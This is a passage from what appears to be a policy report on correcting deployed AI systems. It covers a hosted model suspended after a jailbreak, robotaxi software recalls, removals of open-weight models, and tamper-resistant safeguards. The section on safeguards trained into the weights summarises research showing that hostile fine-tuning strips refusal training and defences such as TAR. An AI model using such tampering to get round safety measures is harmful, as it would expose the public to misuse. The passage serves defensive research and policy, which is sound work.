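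Businesses that had built the models into their products had to find a replacement at short notice. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 9 June and suspended it three days later, but could still offer other Claude models. Switching is harder for some customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to find every tool that called the suspended models, directly or indirectly, and to consider whether their contracts, data rules, testing procedures or industry regulations required a further review before they moved the work to another model.

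This dependence on one version makes any sudden correction disruptive, even when the replacement is good. Suppose the developer in the sign example has a customer that tested its vehicles with one version of the hosted model. If the developer switched that customer to a safer version overnight, the vehicles might misread fewer signs but brake differently, and the customer could no longer rely on its old test results. The problem is worse when hosts change a model without telling anyone, which the section on notifying users covers.

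O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would become less willing to pull models as more businesses relied on them. They gave two early examples of quick shutdowns. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for its abusive posts, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Few other products depended on either one yet. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, but GitHub had already begun offering it in several code editors, on its website and in its mobile app. A developer today may have much less time before a shutdown becomes disruptive.

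Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some users also complained that Fable 5 had become worse and would not answer basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These complaints cannot show how common the failures were, but a stricter filter predictably blocks more harmless requests. Any such classifier will make some mistakes, and a developer under pressure to stop one jailbreak will probably accept more false alarms.

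Zheng advised customers to set up a fallback model for requests that the classifiers blocked. This keeps an application running, but a programmer could find that the weaker fallback model had done part of a job.

### Delays on partner clouds

Many customers reach a hosted model through another company's cloud, so the developer has to coordinate corrections with its partners. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but promised access through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only "as quickly as possible". DeepLearning.AI's article reports that access through those platforms followed soon after.

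The change also reached parts of the same cloud unevenly. On 1 July the Japanese company Classmethod, which resells Anthropic's products, tried three ways of calling Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. A route through data centres in the United States worked, a global route returned errors, and a third interface could not find the model, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Classmethod could not establish the cause of the global route's errors. It had not tested the third interface before the suspension, so that failure may have been unrelated to the restart.

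A slow restart is mainly an inconvenience, but a slow shutdown could leave a dangerous model in use. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any supplier could keep sending their requests to a suspended model. To be sure a correction has taken effect, a developer therefore has to check its partners' servers as well as its own. Contracts can help by requiring partners to apply the same rules. When AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, it noted that Anthropic's extra policies on data retention, safety review and access would apply wherever the model was offered.

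### How easily a state can order a shutdown

The US government could end worldwide access to Fable 5 within hours because one company controlled it. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a named company to obtain a licence at once. The department can send one without the public consultation it normally holds before making a new rule. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

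The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. Foreign customers receive Fable 5's answers while the weights stay on the company's servers, and export law has not traditionally covered this kind of remote use of software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted it already applied. The government could argue that some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, were themselves controlled technology. But to justify cutting off every foreign user, it would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers. Anthropic complied while it negotiated, so the shutdown took effect without anyone settling these questions.

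Recall procedures usually give companies more opportunity to respond, such as a CPSC hearing or a structured dialogue with the European Commission. This delay could be dangerous if attackers were already using a serious jailbreak. But an agency that acts on a narrow jailbreak within a day, without explaining its evidence, may cause more disruption than it prevents.

Developers and governments also lack an agreed scale for how urgent a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the suspension. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could provide the agreed triggers that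 O'Brien and colleagues recommend. A regulator would want to check the scores, though, because the companies drafting the scale have a commercial interest in keeping their models available.

The government kept its power to intervene after it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Businesses outside the United States that rely on an American hosted model have to plan for the possibility that Washington will cut off their access,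 even if the model is working properly.

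## Correcting a fleet that its operator owns

American recall law applies to robotaxis as it does to family cars, but one company may make the driving software, own the cars and run the service. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, can update every car, keep the fleet off certain roads or stop the service altogether, without having to trace buyers or persuade them to visit a dealer.

Waymo often updates all the affected cars within a few weeks, so its completion rate soon reaches 100%. That rate counts the cars that have the new software, whether or not the software fixes the fault, and two of Waymo's fixes are now in doubt.

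### Robotaxi recalls from 2023 to 2026

The table lists ten recalls by Waymo and by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. In six of them, the company installed the fix before it reported the recall to NHTSA.

| Company and fault | Units | Fix installed | Recall reported | Did the fault come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: mispredicted the movement of articulated vehicles | 300 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 | Not in a later recall |
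| Cruise: pulled over after hitting a person on the ground | 950 | On supervised test cars only | 2 November 2023 | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo: mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 | 13 February 2024 | Not in a later recall |
| Waymo: failed to avoid poles | 672 | By 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | Not in a later recall |
| Waymo: hit chains and gates | Over 1,200 | From 7 November 2024 | May 2025 | Not in a later recall |
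| Waymo: passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | Further incidents; inquiry open |
| Waymo: failed to stop for flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits on 20 April 2026 | By 6 May 2026 | Not in a later recall |
| Waymo: entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Similar incidents from October |
| Waymo: entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; cars kept off freeways | 19 November 2026 | No fix to test |
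| Waymo: did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | By 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The early faults were fairly narrow. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April covered software that could misjudge how articulated vehicles move. Waymo's first recall followed a collision in Phoenix with a pickup truck that was facing backwards while being towed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a form named after the federal rule that requires it. NHTSA received that report a month after Waymo had finished updating its cars. For the second recall, over a utility pole, NHTSA received the report four days after Waymo had finished the update, according to the agency's acknowledgement. The third recall concerned software older than a release of 7 November 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*. It became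 public about six months after that release, in May 2025, when newmobility.news' *Autonomous car specialist Waymo recalls more than 1200 vehicles in the U.S* (2025) covered it.

Cruise's second recall was far more serious. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* (2023).

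Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to see how often this could happen. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 2 November, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It had paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and promised to install the fix before restarting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed, so the fix was never tested in that service.

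### The school-bus recall

Waymo introduced its school-bus fault through a routine update. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing and stop arm out.

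The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and on the 30th an internal committee approved an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. A second internal board did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, two weeks after the last car received the update. By then Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions.

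According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have had the fix, since installation took until 17 November.

That cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

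On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). The lack of citations suggests improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

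### Repeated trouble on freeways

Waymo has found it harder to correct how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating its cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways on 25 June.

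*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The later incidents may have had a different cause, but the June update did not remove the danger. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November while it was still working on a remedy.

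Waymo filed another recall the same day for a fault it had already fixed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a collision occurred after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly hid the officer from view.

### What a recall adds when the fix is already installed

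When every car already has the new software, the most obvious benefit of a recall is a public record. People in Austin could see robotaxis passing school buses, but from the recall filing they could learn that a software release had caused the fault and when Waymo found and corrected it.

The record can come late, however, because the five-day deadline for reporting a safety defect starts only once the manufacturer has determined that one exists. Waymo approved the school-bus update more than a month before it decided on a recall. An operator that can fix its fleet quietly has less practical reason to hurry the legal decision.

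A recall also puts a description of the defect on record, which a regulator can use to judge later incidents. Fleet software changes constantly, and without a written description a company could treat each new failure as a separate problem. But the company writes the description and may make it narrow. Waymo defined the school-bus defect as a car moving off before the bus had turned off its signals, and attributed it to software behavior meant to avoid blocking the bus. The January incident put children in the same danger, but that time the car moved off because a person gave it a wrong answer.

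A recall also lets NHTSA challenge a weak remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads, it had only limited where and when they could drive. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Federal law allows the agency to order further action if it finds a remedy inadequate. In the school-bus inquiry, NHTSA can start from a defect that Waymo has already reported instead of proving from scratch that one existed. This is probably the strongest reason to require a recall after a remote fix, because the first fix has often fallen short.

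Finally, filings let companies and regulators compare faults across firms. Cruise reported trouble with articulated vehicles in April 2023, and Waymo hit the towed pickup that December. Both systems had mispredicted vehicles that move in unusual ways, so another developer who read both reports would have good reason to test its own software on trailers.

Unit counts are much less useful for comparing recalls than estimates of risk per mile. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 units to 4,488 mainly because its fleet grew, since a software fault tends to affect every car running that software. Cruise's estimate of risk per mile was informative even with a tenfold range. Waymo gave no such estimate in its reports on school buses, floods or construction zones.

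A fleet recall also lacks the notice that an ordinary recall sends to owners and dealers. Waymo owns the cars, so it told NHTSA that it had no owners or dealers to notify. The children crossing in front of the buses and the crews working on the freeways bore much of the risk but received no notice under the law.

### The argument over the word

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained in February 2023 that calling a remote software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Many people do think a recall means that cars go back to the factory. The Transport Topics headline "3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled" could easily give that impression, though Waymo had updated the cars' software weeks earlier and took none of them back. Companies may also hesitate to report a fault if the word "recall" makes a completed repair sound like a continuing emergency.

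The complaint about the word "recall" is fair, but it is a poor reason to drop the duty. The danger from a software fault does not depend on where the fault is repaired. If companies could file these fixes as ordinary updates, safety defects would be hard to tell apart from new maps and features. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, used the phrase "voluntary software recall", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. "Software recall" is clearer than "recall" alone, and a regulator could add whether the fix is already installed and whether anyone still needs to act.

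### When private owners have the cars

Tesla can also send software to its cars remotely, but customers own most of them. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles in the United States over Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA was concerned that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent an update with extra warnings and checks.

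In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy worked, citing 20 crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, choices that a Waymo passenger does not have. Tesla also had to notify owners, and it could not ground the two million cars because other people owned them.

The fault was also harder to correct because it depended on human behaviour. A robotaxi company can test whether its software now stops for a bus, but Tesla had to get people to supervise more attentively a system that did most of the driving for them. Delivering the fix remotely solved much of the old problem of getting owners to a dealer but did little to ensure that the fix was adequate.

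### Grounding a fleet by permit

A recall does not necessarily take a vehicle off the road. California can do that more quickly, because companies need permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars there. After the October 2023 crash, the DMV pulled Cruise's driverless permits, citing a risk to public safety. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide.

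The DMV used a narrower measure against Waymo, barring the company's cars from the state's freeways, but not from other streets, starting on 11 November 2026. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This puts the burden of proof on the operator. In a recall, by contrast, the company can usually keep its fleet running while NHTSA investigates whether the remedy works, which may take months.

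A state permit applies only within that state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California could not stop the same software from using freeways in other states. Waymo paused those trips itself about a week after the ban began. In the school-bus case, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, but it had no permit to suspend and so could not force the company to comply.

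Grounding the fleet also adds risk if human drivers take over the trips. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Even if the true advantage is much smaller, grounding the whole fleet over a rare fault could lead to more injuries than it prevents. A freeway ban avoids most of that added risk and still keeps the cars away from the road crews.

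### Limits of updating a fleet remotely

Even an operator that controls its fleet needs time to correct it. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus update because it released the software in stages, and it received the last citation it linked to the fault on 14 November, during the rollout. Some updates also require a visit to a depot. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* reports that Waymo's engineers installed the 2024 pole fix in person.

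Installing a correction faster is not always safer, because a rushed one could introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did in thousands of cars. Cruise tested its fix on supervised cars first. Testing is especially important when a fix changes which of two sensible aims takes priority. Waymo's correction prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way, and a car that applied this too broadly might block an ambulance.

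The operator can prepare for lost connections by having each machine check its software version before a trip and start only if it confirms that the version is current. A machine already on the road needs a way to stop safely without help. Pulling over is usually sensible, but it was the wrong response in the Cruise crash, and stopping in place can be dangerous in a freeway lane. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked traffic when they stalled at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out.

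Updating the cars also does not change the people who support them. If remote assistants misjudge a bus's signals, the operator has to change their training, the images they see or when the car accepts their answers.

For these reasons, an operator often does best to restrict the fleet first and repair it later. After a Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from high-risk roads, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

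## What can be corrected after model weights are published

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot restrict every copy while it works on a fix, the way Waymo restricted its fleet, because other people run the copies. It can still take some copies down, make others harder to find, and offer repairs to people willing to install them.

### Four targets of removal

A remedy might aim at the developer's own download page, copies on other sites, derivative models, or private copies on people's computers and servers.

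| Target | What the developer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original download page | Delete it, or put corrected weights there under the same name | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| Copies on other sites | Ask the host to remove them, or send a copyright notice if they break the licence | Copies on sites that refuse, and on file-sharing networks that have no host |
| Derivative models | Publish a corrected base model and ask developers to rebuild on it; end the licence of anyone who has broken its terms | Derivatives whose developers ignore the request, or never said which model they started from |
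| Private copies | Announce the danger and publish a successor | Copies whose holders don't hear about the problem or don't want the fix |

Many programs contain only a model's name and download the weights when they need them. If the developer puts corrected weights on the original download page under the same name, these programs may pick up the correction the next time they download the model. If the developer deletes the page instead, the programs may stop working, and their owners may look for another copy of the faulty version. Replacing the weights does not reach programs that request a particular older version or reuse a stored file, and it gives a changed model to people who may have tested only the old one.

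Asking other sites to remove copies works best against people who don't try very hard to find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such removals a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can still get a model that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Users can also move models between sites in bulk. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models used to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people, users uploaded over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

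Whether a developer can revoke a licence depends on its terms, and revoking it does not delete the copies people already have. Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, grants irrevocable copyright permission, so a developer cannot withdraw it just because the model is faulty. Meta chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Willison wrote about in September 2026, after using its own, more restrictive licences for its Llama models. Stricter terms give a developer more legal grounds to act. In May 2026 the Heretic Free Software Project removed Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled after receiving a legal notice from Meta, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

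### How many copies and derivatives there are

Hugging Face's download records give a rough idea of how widely people copy published models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day to limit the effect of automated downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 of the main open language models. Their cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Lambert and Brand elsewhere give a total of over 3 billion, without reconciling the two figures. Both totals include repeated downloads, so they are not comparable with the total from Longpre and colleagues.

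Download counts can overstate or understate the number of copies in use. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a cloud company may download a model once, store it, and serve it to all its customers. The copies fetched by these tests are probably the easiest to correct, since a program that keeps fetching a model will also fetch its replacement. The cloud company's copy could matter far more, but it adds only one download to the count, the same as a hobbyist's.

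Many people get their copy from someone other than the original developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the lmstudio-community account, which republishes models in forms suited to personal computers, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. The developer DeepSeek was second with 9.6%. A developer that published corrected weights on its own page would therefore also need the repackagers to process and republish them.

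Published models also spread through their derivatives. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face came from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Lambert and Brand. A fault shared by all Qwen models could therefore affect most new derivatives on the site. The figure depends on uploaders stating which model they started from, and it excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and models merely repackaged for local use.

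Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens after someone finds a fault in a model, using 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models (22%) named in public code in 5,040 GitHub repositories. Developers had also built 419 declared derivatives from 136 of the flagged models and used flagged models in 1,239 web apps on Hugging Face.

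One of the flagged models, a text sentiment classifier, was named in 449 repositories and had 24 derivatives. Only four of the derivatives had moved to a safer file format, although changing the format is much simpler than retraining a model. Some of the others triggered security warnings of their own, but nobody had scanned most of them.

These counts don't show that developers saw the warnings and ignored them. Some developers may have written their code before the database flagged the model, and a model's name in public code does not prove that anyone still runs it. The flagged model with the most mentions was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. Still, the four derivatives out of 24 suggest that even a simple repair to a base model may not reach the models people have built from it.

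### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA large language model only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Someone soon posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and within days of the announcement the full model was available over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company can delete it.

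On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. Meta alleged that all or most copies of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

That was an efficient way to make LLaMA harder to find, but it did not affect the file-sharing network. The removal could also have been temporary. If a user disputes a copyright notice, GitHub restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so a developer relying on copyright might have to win a difficult case before it could keep a dangerous model offline.

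Two US senators wrote to Meta about the leak in June, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, but argued that LLaMA would now always be available to people who wanted to misuse it. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and taken down soon after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Withdrawing Alpaca did not affect the leaked LLaMA weights.

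Meta was enforcing its copyright rather than carrying out a safety recall, but a developer attempting a recall would have much the same tools. The leak also exposes a weakness in releasing weights gradually, because a developer that limits access to approved researchers can recall the model only as long as none of them shares the file.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway removed its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the model had been public for almost two years. Runway had created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, a database used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, contained links to sexual images of children. They identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion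 as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

Runway deleted that version from Hugging Face in late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. It did not cite safety, though that may have been the reason.

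By 7 September a community account had put the model back on Hugging Face. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. Another user, ZXC172, posted an archive copy titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, with a note that Runway had taken down the original. When someone reported on Hugging Face's forum that Runway's page was missing, a reply directed them to the community copy, saying it had the same content (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). The commercial host DeepInfra still listed the model in September 2025.

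According to the download history compiled by Longpre and colleagues, the community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 2.4% of all downloads among models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, second only to DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%. An archive copy had another 1.1%.

These figures don't measure how many people used the model for abuse, and nobody has published a careful comparison of its use before and after the removal. Runway's removal of the model may have deterred some casual users. But the model was still easy to find on the same site, so removing it can't have much hindered anyone who wanted it.

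Runway had less legal power over the copies than Meta had over LLaMA, because Stable Diffusion's licence allowed people to redistribute the model. Stability AI had earlier asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face replied that it did not know what the two companies had agreed, and flagged the page while it waited for a formal request. Stability AI later withdrew its request, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*. A site that receives an urgent recall request may likewise have to work out whether the sender has the right to make it.

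### Repairs that holders can install

Developers can do more for people who want a repair. The smallest repair is a corrected prompt template, which sets how software arranges the system prompt, user messages and model answers before the model processes them. With the wrong template, a model may confuse these parts and follow its instructions badly. The developer can publish a new template without changing the weights. But repackaged models often store the template inside the model file, so their users may need to download the whole file again.

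A fix to the software that runs models can reach many of them at once, including derivatives the developer doesn't know about. Nguyen and colleagues examined how 817 code repositories used flagged models, and 332 of them relied mainly on one software library, Transformers. None of the recurring patterns they found in the code included checking where a model came from or making it safe before loading it. Programmers mostly relied on the library's default settings, and some switched protections off. Safer defaults could therefore protect people who update the library, even if they never saw a warning about a particular model.

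This works for faults in how software opens or runs a model. It would do little about the misread sign, because a general-purpose library cannot determine which signs a delivery robot should obey. Anyone using the downloaded model to steer a vehicle would have to add the step that interprets the scene and run it on fast enough hardware.

Filters against deliberate misuse are different, because the person who must install the filter may be the person it is meant to stop. Casper and colleagues still consider filters very valuable to release alongside open weights. For example, a company that offers an open-weight model to the public may want a filter to keep its customers from misusing the model.

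A developer can also publish a successor with corrected weights. Some holders will switch for its other improvements even if they don't care about the fault. Others may delay, especially if they have trained the old model on their own data and would need to repeat that training.

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), a study of how software projects reuse published models, suggests that sites such as Hugging Face should publish each model's licence terms, compatibility limits and retirement dates in a form that programs can read. Programmers' tools could then flag outdated models automatically. This would not help with copies that have lost their original name, and someone who wanted an old model for its faults could ignore the warning.

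### Safeguards trained into the weights

Because users can remove a filter, researchers have tried to build lasting safeguards into the weights. Ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because further training can undo it, even by accident when someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which had extra defences against tampering. For every model, at least one method of tampering defeated the safeguards while preserving most of the model's general ability. Each model had at most 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. The tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has dangerous knowledge.

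One of the five defences was TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the weights to make those attempts fail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams later found that TAR struggled to withstand further training. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

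Inventors of other defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues note that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Inventors may test only the attacks they have prepared for, while an attacker can keep trying different settings until one works.

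One possible explanation is that training a finished model to refuse, or to "unlearn" a subject, mostly hides what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Under the stricter filter, the team discarded any document with at least two terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter used a second AI model in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

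The team then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

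The result is impressive for a safeguard in published weights, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get. The team drew its material from research datasets and tests that had cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be harder still to assemble, though nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle this would be.

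The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A separate defence reduced this problem, but every defence failed when the team both supplied the information and trained the models further. The models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to act as chatbots. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filtering can slow an attacker than that it would make a leading model safe to publish.

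Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues, whose 2026 review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, report that another team's attempt to apply filtering to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may also be hard to remove knowledge of cyberattacks without removing knowledge of cyberdefence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that researchers still lack a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

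Filtering the training data would not have stopped the robot from misreading the sign, since a delivery robot needs to read signs. A developer also cannot filter the training data of a model it has already published. It could train a successor on filtered data, but an attacker could keep using the old weights.

### How much use a recall might reach

Suppose people use an open-weight model a million times a day, and 1,000 of those uses are by people determined to misuse it. The developer announces a recall and publishes a corrected version. The table divides ordinary use and determined misuse by who runs the model. The percentages are invented, but they reflect that people set on misuse are likely to avoid hosts that monitor them and unlikely to install a safer version.

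| Who runs the model | Ordinary use | Determined misuse | After the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts that comply | 70% | 5% | They serve the corrected version |
| People who run their own copy and update it | 15% | 0% | They use the corrected version |
| People who keep a private copy of the old weights | 15% | 95% | Nothing changes |

The share of use that the recall reaches is:

reach = share on compliant hosts + share on private copies whose holders update

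The recall reaches 70% + 15% = 85% of ordinary use, or 849,150 of 999,000 daily uses. It reaches 5% + 0% = 5% of determined misuse, or 50 of 1,000. In total it reaches 849,200 uses, which is also about 85%.

Even 5% is probably too high, because people who were misusing the old version can download a private copy once hosts switch to the corrected one. If 40 of the 50 affected uses move to private copies, the recall stops only 10 of the original 1,000, or 1%.

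The share of ordinary use that the recall reaches depends heavily on the assumptions. If compliant hosts handled only 40% of ordinary use and people who update handled another 20%, the recall would reach 60% of it. The recall would still reach little misuse as long as the old weights were easy to obtain and most people bent on misuse preferred to run them privately.

Nobody has good enough data to replace the invented percentages. Lambert and Brand used figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, but these covered only the ten most-used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's users and selection of models too limited to represent the whole field. Such figures also omit private use.

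A single completion rate could therefore mislead a regulator. At 85%, this hypothetical recall would look better than the average American vehicle recall, even if 99% of the misuse continued. The same rate would be a real success in correcting the misread sign, because people who want their robots to follow the right route have no reason to keep the fault.

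## The duty to patch

Most people who built the model from the running example into a robot would welcome a fix for the misread sign, but it is less clear whether the law requires anyone to give them one. Patching involves four tasks: finding faults, producing a fix, making it available and getting it installed. The table shows which of these tasks each of four sets of rules imposes, and on whom.

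| Rules, and who must act | Find faults | Produce a fix | Make it available | Get it installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Yes, through regular tests and reviews | Yes, for security flaws, during a support period | Yes, normally free of charge | Partly: automatic updates by default where suitable, which users can switch off |
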